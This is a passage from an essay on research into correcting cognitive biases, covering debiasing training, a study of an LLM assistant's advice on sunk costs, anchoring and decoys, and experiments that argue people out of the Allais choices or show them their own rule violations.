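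The students picked their own training sessions, so the better decision makers might have chosen earlier ones. Sellier and colleagues checked for this by comparing only students who played the game within three days before or after the case. The difference was larger in this group, at 48 against 73 percent, but the group had only 94 students. The effect was not significantly smaller among students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, but not significantly more against it. The training seems to have made them less eager to defend the tempting option, although they may have written their arguments to justify a decision they had already made.

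Korteling and colleagues looked for evidence that such effects last and carry over to new settings. They counted only studies that measured effects at least two weeks after training or tested real behaviour in a new setting. Of 52 studies, 12 qualified, and only the business-case study properly tested behaviour in a new setting. Eleven of the 12 used games or videos, mostly on the handful of biases that interest intelligence analysts. Only one experiment covered sunk costs. The reviewers concluded that there was insufficient evidence that such training substantially helps people in real life. They suspect that the business students had learned a trick for testing hypotheses without changing their wider habits of thought.

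Their scepticism is reasonable, but one of their arguments depends on misreading a figure. They say the training carried over for about 19 percent of the students and call this a low number. The 19 percent is a relative reduction in bad choices, and the experiment can't show which students would have chosen differently without training.

Later evidence points to a modest average benefit. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. Combining 41 of them gave an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would do better than about 60 percent of untrained ones. The true effect may be smaller, because every trial had a high or unclear risk of bias in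 its methods and unsuccessful trials appear to have gone unpublished.

In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, members of that team write that games worked better than lectures and that students needed to make decisions and get immediate feedback. Overconfidence responded well to feedback, but confirmation bias hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with the detective game's success unless, as Korteling and colleagues suspect, the game improved only a narrow skill. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* tested lessons for high school students on seeing causes where there are none. Encouragingly, the effect appeared six months later on a task with different content.

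These findings suggest that an AI assistant could help in a way that classroom teaching cannot. If people fail to use what they know because nothing reminds them, an assistant could remind them when they are making a choice.

### Rules of thumb

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) report much larger effects in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, using a method that comes close to asking for endorsement. They followed 397 students in philosophy courses at an American university, 113 of whom took a critical thinking class that taught five rules. One rule is that sunk costs are never a reason for choosing one course of action over another. Students learned it with a rhyme about wasted money and time: "when making decisions it's best to forget 'em".

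The class introduced each rule with an easy case. For sunk costs, the case was a young person who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort already put into it. Most students saw what was wrong, stated the rule themselves and committed to it. For the rest of the semester they met harder cases, in which they were inclined to break the rule. The teacher then reminded them of their commitment and let them resolve the inconsistency. According to Bishop and colleagues, students admitted, often with some chagrin, that they had made an error.

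Before and after the semester, students rated how much reason a set of facts gave for a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). On the sunk-cost question, the trained students' average fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the average in other philosophy classes stayed at about 5.5. The effect was 2.01 standard deviations. Earlier classroom teaching on sunk costs had an effect of 0.36, and 15 minutes of mindfulness meditation had an effect of between 0.49 and 0.75. Sixteen months later, on a new question, trained students averaged 1.9 and the others 4.2, but only 94 of the 397 students answered, 28 of them trained. Trained students did not become much more critical of good arguments, so they had not just learned to doubt everything. Training had no significant effect on the gambler's fallacy, probably because most students already answered that question well.

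The students chose their own courses, and one of the researchers taught the training classes. The tests had only one question per rule, in a format similar to the training. A low rating may mean that a student now rejects sunk costs, or only that she knows which answer her teacher considers correct.

Her admission of error raises a further problem, because a student who accepts the rule in the easy case and breaks it in a hard one can become consistent either by changing her judgment or by deciding that the rule has exceptions. Someone might agree that past effort is no reason to stay in a bad relationship and still think it is a reason to finish a marathon. The class treats the rule as correct, and quizzes reward students for applying it. Bishop and colleagues write that none of the thousands of students they have taught has publicly refused to commit to a rule. The rules may be convincing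 in easy cases, but students are also likely to agree when a teacher asks for a commitment in front of the class.

### The bias blind spot

People who believe that only others are biased have little reason to take a class or ask an assistant for help. The ticket holder may agree that many people fall for the sunk cost fallacy and sincerely deny that she is doing so tonight.

Training can reduce this blind spot. In the first experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, the game reduced it by 0.98 standard deviations immediately and by 0.89 after eight weeks, about twice the effect of the video. The French business students who had played the game also showed less of the blind spot than those who had not. But the studies that Korteling and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. One team found that a different game reduced the blind spot, but when they ran a similar experiment, neither game nor video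 reduced it.

A better score on this scale means that a person sees herself as about as biased as other people, not that she can spot the bias in a particular decision. The trained business students were also less confident in their solutions. Lower confidence may make people more open to good corrections, but perhaps also to bad ones.

Because of the blind spot, an assistant that waits to be asked may miss the people who most need help. But if it speaks up unasked, it has to flag errors that people don't believe they are making, and some of those people will be right.

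### An experiment with AI advice

The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares several such designs. The team, which applies behavioural science to public policy, recruited adults in the United Kingdom and the United States in August 2025 and analysed answers from 3,793 of them. Participants responded to scenarios built to produce four biases, and to a moral dilemma. For each bias, half the participants saw a version of the scenario with the biasing feature, and the other half saw a version without it or with the opposite feature. The difference between the two groups' answers measures the bias.

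The team also randomly assigned participants to four groups, or arms. One group had no AI. The other three had Pip, an assistant built on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 that already had access to the question on the screen.

- In the "Click" arm, people could open a chat with Pip or ignore it.
- In the "Shown" arm, Pip's advice was harder to avoid, and Pip was free to recommend an answer.
- In the "Reflective" arm, Pip had instructions to hold back answers and ask open questions, such as what a successful outcome would look like. It could also name common decision traps.

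In the sunk-cost scenario, a volunteer had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and was then offered a better room in the library for free. Half the participants read that the club had paid the full $300 for the hotel, and half read that it had paid a $30 deposit and owed $270 more. Neither payment was refundable. Without AI, the share who stayed with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher among participants who read that the club had paid in full. In the Shown arm, the gap was 16 points.

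To measure outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, the team asked people to imagine driving a passenger to the airport in a taxi. An accurate app reported that drivers arrived late 15 percent of the time on one route and 11 percent on the other. Participants read that they had taken the better route and that the passenger had either caught the flight or missed it. Without AI, the share who would switch to the worse route was 32 percentage points higher after a missed flight than after a caught one. In the Shown arm, the difference was 10 points.

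In the anchoring task, participants first said whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below a figure that the question described as random. The figure was 100 for half of them and 50,000 for the rest. They then gave their own estimates. The higher figure raised the median estimate by about 24,000 without AI and by about 2,000 in the Shown arm. The correct answer is about 9,900.

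Pip's advice worsened the fourth bias, the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. A magazine offered an online subscription for $59 or a print and online subscription for $125. Half the participants also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125, which offered less than the combined subscription for the same price.

| Size of the bias | No AI | Click | Shown | Reflective |
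|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs: rise in share keeping the hotel | 29 points | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias: rise in share taking the worse route | 32 points | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring: rise in median estimate | 24,000 | 9,600 | 2,000 | 19,600 |
| Decoy: fall in share choosing the cheap option | 10 points | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Most of these figures follow from the team's regression table. For anchoring in the Shown arm, the table implies a shift of about 800 instead of the 2,000 in the main results. In these four rows, no difference between the Reflective arm and the arm without AI was statistically significant at the usual level.

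### What the advice changed

Pip probably reduced anchoring by supplying a fact. Among people who saw the low anchor, the median estimate of how many babies are born each day was about 600 without AI and about 8,800 in the Shown arm, close to the truth. In the Reflective arm, it was only about 300. Open questions can't help someone who doesn't know the number.

The sunk-cost result is harder to interpret because the two versions of the scenario also differ in future costs. A club that has paid $300 can use the hotel at no further cost, while a club that has paid $30 must pay another $270 to use it. Suppose the organiser prefers the hotel for a reason the scenario doesn't mention, such as members already having the address. She may sensibly keep the hotel when it costs nothing more and drop it when it costs another $270. Some of the 29 points may therefore reflect good reasoning. Pip argued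 that the library was better whatever the club had spent, which may have persuaded sensible organisers as well as those honouring a sunk cost.

Pip's advice on the magazine was incoherent. When the decoy was absent, Pip could describe the $125 price as an anchor and push people towards the cheaper subscription, which the Behavioural Insights Team considers a misuse of the concept of anchoring. When the decoy was present, Pip identified it and explained how it worked, but then recommended the expensive subscription as the most logical choice on a direct comparison, which is the comparison the decoy invites. A user could come away believing that she had avoided the decoy's influence. The team also could not reproduce the usual decoy effect in the group without AI, where the decoy did not raise the share of people choosing the expensive subscription.

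Reflective Pip did affect judgments of the moral dilemma. People judged whether it was acceptable to switch a train onto a side track, killing one person to save five, and whether it was acceptable to push a man off a bridge to save the five. Far more people accept the first, but the gap was about 71 points without AI and 56 in the Reflective arm, perhaps because Pip's questions led people to notice the similarity. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the two acts really are alike. The team notes that Kantian ethics distinguishes them, since pushing the man uses him as a means.

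At the end, the team removed Pip and gave everyone two new scenarios. In one, people said how likely they were to see a film with terrible reviews, with or without a ticket they had already paid for. The other offered gym memberships with or without a decoy. The size of the biases did not differ significantly between the arms. These scenarios therefore detected no learning from a few minutes of advice, which fits the finding that training works through practice and feedback. The lack of learning matters less if the assistant is always available, but then the person depends on it for every such decision.

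### Who stayed, and what they saw

Many participants left before the end, especially in the arms with AI. In the group without AI, 94 percent finished, compared with 83 percent in the Click arm, 70 percent in the Shown arm and 65 percent in the Reflective arm. Pip took up to ten seconds to answer, and the median time rose from about six minutes without AI to nearly ten in the Shown and Reflective arms. Those who finished tended to be younger, have higher incomes and be employed less often. They may also have been more willing to take AI advice, which would inflate Pip's apparent effect.

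The Behavioural Insights Team checked how much this could distort the results using Lee bounds, a method that removes people from the arms with fewer dropouts in whatever way would change the comparison most. Under these worst-case assumptions, some of the effects shrink substantially or even reverse. They may still be real, but the size of each effect is much less certain than the averages suggest.

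The team also describes the Shown arm in two ways. In the summary, people saw AI advice by default, but in the description of the method, they had to send Pip at least one message before they could answer. The appendix supports the second version, since the team blames the dropouts there on "forcing participants to engage with AI". If people had to ask for advice, the experiment provides little evidence about how they would react to a correction they hadn't asked for. The appendix also contains a smaller error. It lists 1,081 people in the Click arm after the team removed the fastest, more than the 1,072 who had finished. The correct number is probably 1,018, which brings the total to 3,793.

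Pip's trouble with the decoy is not unusual. Language models have biases of their own, and instructions to avoid them can make their answers worse. In *CogBias* (2026), debiasing instructions raised the average accuracy of three models on questions about framing effects from 18 to 24 percent. But they lowered it from 43 to 22 percent on questions about hyperbolic discounting, and from 33 to 17 percent on questions about mental accounting, which means treating money differently depending on its label. The paper suggests that the instructions interfered with valid rules of thumb, so an assistant that tries too hard to be unbiased might give worse advice on saving and spending.

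Whether a language model shows a bias can also depend on the setting. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) tested whether models honour sunk costs by continuing to invest in a failing project. They rarely did so as individual investors or advisers, but models deliberating as equals did so in 99 percent of trials. A company that uses AI advice to reduce sunk-cost bias could bring the bias back by replacing a single AI adviser with a committee of them.

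An AI's bias can also spread to its users. Nick von Felten's *Beyond Isolation* (2025) cites an experiment by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot in which an AI system that showed too many white men as financial managers made people's judgments more biased. Accurate AI advice improved people's judgments. Von Felten adds that researchers have studied how to remove bias from AI far more than how AI might reduce bias in people.

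### Changed answers and agreement

Nearly all these experiments score an answer as better when it moves towards a norm that the researchers chose. For the engine graphs and the number of births, that is enough to show an improvement. For the hotel room, it shows only that people changed their answers. A participant who switched to the library may have realised that the money was gone, or she may have trusted Pip without following its argument, or wanted to finish the survey.

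A few studies come closer to measuring whether people endorse the correction. Korteling and colleagues describe one in which participants reported, four weeks after training, whether they remembered deciding differently because of it. Of those who had practised spotting the same statistical error in different situations, 58 percent said yes, compared with 32 percent of those who had only learned definitions and remedies. But someone can remember a changed decision and regret it. The Behavioural Insights Team asked participants how satisfied they were with Pip, but that measures their view of the service, not of any change in their judgment. Bishop and colleagues' students called their earlier judgments errors, but they did so in class, and the researchers did not count how many would have preferred to give up the rule.

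The Behavioural Insights Team could have tested for endorsement by showing each participant her answers with and without Pip, giving her the case for each, and asking which one she stood by. The organiser who moved her meeting to the library might then have kept the change, or rejected it because her members already had the hotel's address.

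## Arguing people out of the Allais choices

Psychologists and economists have used a test of this kind since the 1960s. They ask people to choose between gambles, give them an argument that they chose wrongly, and let them choose again. Most of these experiments use a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952 as an objection to expected utility theory.

### Two choices that do not fit together

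Allais stated his prizes in millions of francs. Savage later restated the two-part problem in dollars, and *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reproduces his version.

- In the first, Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 has a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- In the second, Gamble 3 has an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and otherwise pays nothing. Gamble 4 has a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise pays nothing.

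Many people prefer Gamble 1 in the first part and Gamble 4 in the second. Savage thought they choose the certain fortune in the first part because the chance of a larger one doesn't make up for even a small risk of winning nothing. In the second part, he thought, they choose the bigger prize because they will probably win nothing either way and the chances of winning are nearly equal.

Each reason sounds sensible, but expected utility theory rules out the combination. The theory gives every prize a number *u*, its utility to the person, and values a gamble by averaging the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 therefore has

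*u*(500,000) > 0.10 *u*(2,500,000) + 0.89 *u*(500,000) + 0.01 *u*(0).

Subtracting 0.89 *u*(500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 *u*(500,000) > 0.10 *u*(2,500,000) + 0.01 *u*(0).

If she also prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10 *u*(2,500,000) + 0.90 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(500,000) + 0.89 *u*(0).

Subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides gives the opposite of the previous line. No utilities satisfy both inequalities, however cautious the person is and however much she wants the larger prize.

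The algebra shows that the choices violate the theory, but few people would change their minds because of it. Under Savage's more intuitive sure-thing principle, outcomes that are the same whichever option a person chooses should not affect the choice. He illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

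To apply the principle to Allais's problem, Savage imagined a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under Gambles 1 and 2, and the same under Gambles 3 and 4. Without the last column, which lists those payoffs, the two parts of the problem are identical. By the sure-thing principle, a person who takes Gamble 1 should also take Gamble 3, and a person who takes Gamble 2 should also take Gamble 4.

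### Savage's second thoughts

Allais put the problem to Savage over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, which violated an axiom of his own theory. In his book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he described how thinking of the gambles as lottery tickets changed his mind. He reasoned that the only question in both pairs was whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote, "I have corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answers.

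Savage could see from the table that his choices had to match, but not which one to change. He decided that by consulting his taste. Someone more willing to take risks could accept the same argument, keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

Dietrich and colleagues examine whether this counts as reasoning. The philosopher John Broome doubts that believing rationality requires something can lead people to satisfy the requirement. As Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct his reasoning, Savage avoids this difficulty because he starts from two attitudes he already has rather than from a belief about rationality. If the winning ticket is between 1 and 11, he would rather have Gamble 3, and if it is any other ticket, he doesn't mind which gamble he has. He concludes that he would rather have Gamble 3.

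So people can reason their way to satisfying an axiom and teach others to do the same. But Dietrich and colleagues deny that Savage's example supports the idea that behavioural scientists can identify and counteract errors in other people's choices. An assistant whose only information was that Savage's choices clashed might have made them consistent by switching him to Gamble 2, which he did not want.

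They also point out that the ticket argument works by describing the two parts in a way that leaves out the difference between them. Allais could reply that this difference was his whole point. The 89 tickets in the last column all win in Gamble 1, which makes the prize certain, but they all lose in Gamble 3. A very prudent person may care about having a guarantee, and she can't tell whether she has one while her hand covers the last column.

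Later economists mostly treated the problem as evidence of how people behave. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, argues that Allais meant it as an argument about how rational people may choose. Allais claimed that for some people, in some states of mind, it could be "entirely irrational" to follow the axiom. He wanted to settle the matter by observing the choices of people who were rational on other grounds. He questioned decision theorists and students at the École des Mines, an elite engineering school. Mongin doubts that academic reputation or success in exams is a good sign of rationality.

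The two sides also disagreed about what an axiom is. According to *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014), Savage treated axioms as general characterisations, while Allais treated each one as an exact empirical claim that observations could refute directly. In 1952 Savage and the economist Milton Friedman argued that the axioms are so appealing on introspection that people would not deliberately break them. Half a century later, the economist Chris Starmer objected that one cannot infer behaviour from a rule's appeal without evidence that people who find the rule appealing also follow it. Experimenters can gather some of this evidence by explaining the rule to people and then asking them to choose again.

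### The first experiments

Kenneth MacCrimmon ran the first of them with 38 business people and published it in 1968. In Mongin's account, the participants made choices like Allais's, framed as simple financial decisions, and then read two written answers that supposedly came from other participants. One answer defended choices that fit the axiom, and the other defended Allais's pair by appealing to the value of certainty. The participants wrote down which answer they preferred and why. They repeated this several times with small variations, then discussed their choices with MacCrimmon in person.

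During MacCrimmon's interviews, people moved towards the axiom. But when an experimenter explains something to check that participants have understood it, they may take the explanation as a hint about the right answer. MacCrimmon did not report how many of those who moved ended up with choices that matched the reasons they accepted.

In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Between rounds, participants who had broken the principle read an argument for it in Savage's style, and those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's choices. In the second round, 17 of the 29 participants chose Allais's pair, so most had either resisted Savage's argument or accepted Allais's. However, the gambles were hypothetical, and 29 people are too few for much statistical analysis.

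In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky reversed the order and had 39 other people read and rate both arguments before choosing. Their ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but their choices clearly fit expected utility theory, so whether they endorsed the axiom depends on whether we go by their ratings or their choices. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two experiments and drew no overall conclusion.

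In a 1974 experiment by Herbert Moskowitz, participants discussed the problem among themselves between two rounds of choices. Their choices moved closer to expected utility theory, but a substantial share still made the Allais choices. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked 19 people to rate general rules of choice from 0 to 10. Ten of them made choices that fit expected utility theory completely on problems like Allais's, yet on average these ten rated its rules lower than a rule in favour of certainty. Most rules got high ratings, which suggests that people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding rule they are shown. If so, an assistant cannot learn much by asking a user whether she accepts a principle in general.

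### Both arguments, with real money

In a study published in 2024, the economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment online, with real payments and 147 volunteers at the University of Osnabrück. Each participant made 32 choices between lotteries. A computer then picked one of those choices at random and paid out the lottery the participant had chosen. The average payment was €13.05, including €5 for taking part.

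Two of the first 30 choices formed a problem like Allais's. In each, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever lottery a participant chose, so the sure-thing principle required participants to choose the safer lottery both times or the riskier one both times. The Allais choices were the safer lottery the first time and the riskier one the second. The other 28 choices were there to check that people behaved online as they do in laboratories. They made up 12 tests of expected utility theory, nine of which reproduced violations that earlier researchers had found.

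Humphrey and Kruse then showed participants their own answers to the two choices, with an argument for the opposite behaviour. They introduced the argument as the view of some economists, and told participants that there were no right or wrong answers and that nobody had to follow the advice. Participants made both choices again afterwards.

Before the arguments, 60 people, or 41 percent, violated the principle, and afterwards 61 did. Almost half of the participants had switched between complying and violating, but the switches in each direction nearly cancelled out, so the total barely changed.

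| First choices | Then complied | Then chose Allais's pair | Then chose the reverse pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 54 | 31 | 2 | 87 |
| Violated | 32 | 19 | 9 | 60 |
| All | 86 | 50 | 11 | 147 |

Of the 60 people who had violated the principle, 32 (53 percent) complied after reading the argument for it. Of the 87 who had complied, 33 (38 percent) then violated it, and 31 of these chose Allais's pair.

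If Humphrey and Kruse had argued only for the sure-thing principle, as a teacher of decision theory would, and everyone who already complied had repeated their choices, violations would have fallen from 41 to 19 percent. The researchers could have reported that most violators endorsed the correction once somebody explained it, which would count as a success for the principle by Gilboa's standard. A follower of Allais who argued only against the principle could have raised violations to 63 percent and reported that many people give it up once they hear the case against it. Both reports would have been accurate, but readers of either one would not have learned that the opposite argument also works.

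An assistant that gives the ticket holder only the economist's case for ignoring sunk costs has the same problem as the one-sided researcher. If she agrees, she might have agreed just as readily with a good case for going. The assistant could test this by giving her the best argument on each side, perhaps including Doody's point that she may have bought the ticket to make herself go. It could also check whether people who already ignore sunk costs change their minds when they hear that argument.

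The arguments also made Allais's pair the more common violation. In the first round, the reverse pair (riskier, then safer) was about as common as Allais's. In the second round, 50 people chose Allais's pair and 11 chose the reverse. Humphrey and Kruse know of no argument for the reverse pair, and people gave it up easily. The counts in their paper imply that between 18 and 27 people chose it at first, and 16 of them switched to complying. We would expect this if the reverse pair was usually a slip and Allais's pair often was not.

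Humphrey and Kruse go further and conclude that Allais's argument is more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people moved from compliance to Allais's pair and only 16 moved the other way. But many more people complied at first, so more people could switch to Allais's pair. Allais's argument moved 36 percent of the people who had complied. Between 33 and 42 people must have chosen Allais's pair in the first round, so Savage's argument moved between 38 and 48 percent of them. By this measure, Allais's argument was no more persuasive than Savage's.

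### What it means to stay or switch

Of the 60 people who first violated the principle, 28 still did after reading an argument against doing so. Humphrey and Kruse take such persistence as evidence that violating the principle can be reasonable. Some of these people may have understood the argument and decided that certainty mattered more to them. Others may not have understood it, like the person in Gilboa's example who counts as rational only because she didn't follow the explanation. The experiment can't distinguish these groups, because the closing questionnaire asked about age, gender and studies but not about reasons. The nine people who ended with the reverse pair seem unlikely to have considered the argument and rejected it, since no one has offered a reason to choose that pair.

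The 32 who changed their minds are no easier to interpret. A violator has chosen the safer lottery once and the riskier lottery once, so changing either answer makes her comply. If people ignored the argument and changed each answer at random with a probability of 20 percent, a violator would have a 32 percent chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) of changing exactly one answer and being counted as endorsing the principle. The observed share was 53 percent, but Humphrey and Kruse had no group that chose again without reading an argument, so nobody knows how much of that share would have occurred without one. Reconsidering the choices may also increase compliance. Herweg and colleagues review studies in which people reconsidered earlier choices without being taught about axioms, and overall their choices became more consistent with expected utility theory.

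Random changes can't explain the movement towards Allais's pair. If people who had complied were switching at random, roughly equal numbers would have moved to Allais's pair and to the reverse pair, but 31 moved to Allais's pair and 2 to the reverse. Noise doesn't explain the original phenomenon either, according to Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues. They developed a way to separate noise from preferences without assuming a particular model of how people choose, and found a systematic preference for the pattern in Allais's problem.

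People may also switch because they sense what the experimenter wants (a demand effect). Attributing an argument to economists in an economics experiment makes this more likely. Humphrey and Kruse reply that if people were just trying to please the experimenter, both arguments should have moved the same share of them, but Savage's moved 53 percent and Allais's 36 percent. This difference rules out only the extreme case in which nobody responds to the content. Some people could have switched to please the experimenter while others were persuaded, with Savage's argument persuading more people than Allais's.

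Their second reply is stronger. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Kruse compared people who read only the argument against their own choices with people who also read the argument for them. The two groups were about equally likely to switch. If people switched only because the text told them to, those who read conflicting arguments should have behaved differently. The comparison also suggests that an assistant can present both sides without making people more likely to keep their first answer.

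Even a sincere switch may not be final. In the main experiment, participants who switched after reading one argument did not then read the other and choose a third time. Some of the 32 new compliers might have switched back after reading Allais's case, as might some of the 31 converts to Allais after reading Savage's. Even after talking with Allais and writing his own counterargument, Savage was still drawn to his first answers two years later. A student who reads one paragraph on a screen has considered the question far less, so an assistant should treat her new answer as provisional.

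The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues that we should decide which norms are right through philosophical debate rather than such experiments, because a norm that theorists adjust to fit people's answers can no longer serve as a benchmark for finding biases. This is a fair objection to Humphrey and Kruse's conclusion that Allais was correct, but a weaker one to the endorsement test, which depends on whether the particular person accepts the norm. Even if the sure-thing principle is the right rule for rational choice, an assistant would still lack permission to impose it on the 28 people who kept violating it.

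The results come from a single pair of lottery choices, and how often people make the Allais choices depends heavily on the prizes and how researchers present them. But Humphrey and Meickmann (2022) found similar results for another inconsistency, in which people plan to wait for a larger payment but prefer a smaller one when it is close.

Humphrey and Kruse published a further study in 2025. According to Herweg and colleagues, participants again often kept choices that violated an axiom, and the two again concluded that people saw these choices as reasonable in context. The economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck had reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, after showing people where their choices conflicted with rules they had accepted earlier. In the 2025 study, Humphrey and Kruse criticise Nielsen and Rehbeck for letting people revise only if they had accepted a rule and then broken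 it, which leaves out everyone who never accepted the rule.

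## Showing people their own inconsistencies

An adviser who argues for a rule puts some pressure on the listener to accept it. Experimenters can reduce this pressure by asking people in advance which rules they want to follow, then showing them where their later choices broke those rules. An assistant could do the same for the ticket holder. A month before the concert, it would ask whether she wants to ignore money she can't get back. When she orders the taxi, it would show her that answer next to the order and ask whether she wants to change either one.

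### Rules that choose for you

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried this method with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They tested transitivity and five other choice axioms:

- **Irrelevant alternatives:** whoever picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available.
- **Dominance:** if one lottery offers at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level of winnings, and a better chance for some level, choose it.
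- **Independence:** whoever prefers lottery A to lottery B should still prefer A after someone mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion.
- **Branch independence:** if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing that part with something else in both should not change the choice.
- **Consistency:** whoever picks A over B once should do so again.

Merely saying that a rule sounds reasonable has no consequences, so Nielsen and Rehbeck offered each rule as an algorithm that would choose on the participant's behalf. Coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. If a participant accepted transitivity, then preferred blue to orange and orange to green, the algorithm would give her blue rather than green without asking. If she declined the rule, she would make that choice herself. Any of these decisions could determine her pay, so accepting a rule meant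 consenting in advance to choices with money at stake.

Participants also had to accept or decline a reversed version of each rule, which Nielsen and Rehbeck call a control axiom. Under reversed transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C instead of A. Hardly anyone has a reason to want this, so acceptance of reversed rules roughly measures how often people accept a rule because they are confused, eager to please or reluctant to decide. About 85 percent of participants accepted the real rules, and about 10 percent accepted the reversed ones.

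Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had modelled on ones that produced many violations in earlier experiments. Wanting a rule did not help people follow it. They broke accepted rules 30 percent of the time and declined rules 24 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

In one typical conflict, a participant chose among a 20 percent chance of $10, a 40 percent chance of $6, and a 20 percent chance of $7, and picked the first. When the choice was only between the first two, she picked the 40 percent chance of $6. The $7 lottery may have acted as a decoy for the $10 lottery, like the print-only subscription in the magazine offer.

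In the revision stage, the screen showed the rule the participant had accepted next to her choices that broke it, and explained which choices would have followed it. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck's instructions said that she might like both the rule and her choices, and that she did not have to make them agree.

In 47 percent of the 468 violations, people changed their choices to fit the rule. In 13 percent they dropped the rule and kept their choices, and in 37 percent they left the conflict unresolved. In the remaining 3 percent they changed both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

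### Subtracting a control

The 47 percent is an endorsement rate, but it includes changes that have nothing to do with agreement. Some people will alter a choice because a screen has drawn attention to it. The reversed rules give an estimate of how often this happens, since people who had accepted a reversed rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it in 20 percent of cases. Let *E* be the number of violations that people change to fit a rule, divided by the number of violations they see. The endorsement rate with a control subtracted is then

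*E*(rule) − *E*(reversed rule) = 0.47 − 0.20 = 0.27.

The difference slightly understates agreement, because some people who would have changed their choices anyway may also agree with the rule. Suppose people change their choices in a share *c* of violations whatever the rule is, and otherwise change them only if they agree with it. If *e* is the share who agree, then the share of violations in which people change their choices is *E* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*e*, so *e* = (*E* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). With *E* = 0.47 and *c* = 0.20, *e* is about 0.34.

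Both calculations assume that people feel the same pressure to follow a sensible rule as a silly one. The control removes too little if a sensible rule carries more authority, and too much if people who accept a silly rule are unusually confused or obedient. Nielsen and Rehbeck partly checked for this by looking only at people who had accepted both a rule and its reversal. They changed their choices to fit the real rule in 40 percent of violations and the reversed rule in 19 percent, a difference of 21 percentage points.

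The averages hide large differences between rules.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit reversed rule | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% | 64 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% | 66 |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% | 36 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% | 30 |
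| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% | 10 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% | −15 |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% | 27 |

The overall rate depends on how many questions Nielsen and Rehbeck asked about each rule. Dominance accounted for 41 percent of the violations and had the lowest endorsement rate. If all six rules counted equally, the rate before subtraction would be 57 percent instead of 47.

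Some of the differences in the last column are also less reliable than they look. The controls for consistency, branch independence and dominance are based on only 7, 8 and 16 violations. For transitivity, 32 of the 41 violations came from people switching back and forth on a list of choices between one lottery and gradually rising sums of money. Nielsen and Rehbeck could not apply reversed transitivity to that list, so the 66-point difference is between two different tasks.

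### Two rules out of six

Researchers have widely cited the pooled result. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, found that 55 of 86 papers citing the experiment used it to support reading violations as mistakes, or as evidence that people will revise towards the axioms. They reanalysed the data rule by rule, and gave each person equal weight however many violations she had made. For each person they calculated

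reconciliation rate = (*v*₁ − *v*₂)/*v*₁,

where *v*₁ is the share of relevant choices that broke the rule at first and *v*₂ is the share that still broke it after she revised her choices. Someone who broke a rule in two of four tests and then corrected one has a rate of (0.50 − 0.25)/0.50, or 50 percent.

By this measure, people revised towards the real rule significantly more than towards its reversal only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. There was no reliable difference for the other four rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck had found the same for independence when they repeated that part of their study online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of violations and to fit its reversal also in 31 percent.

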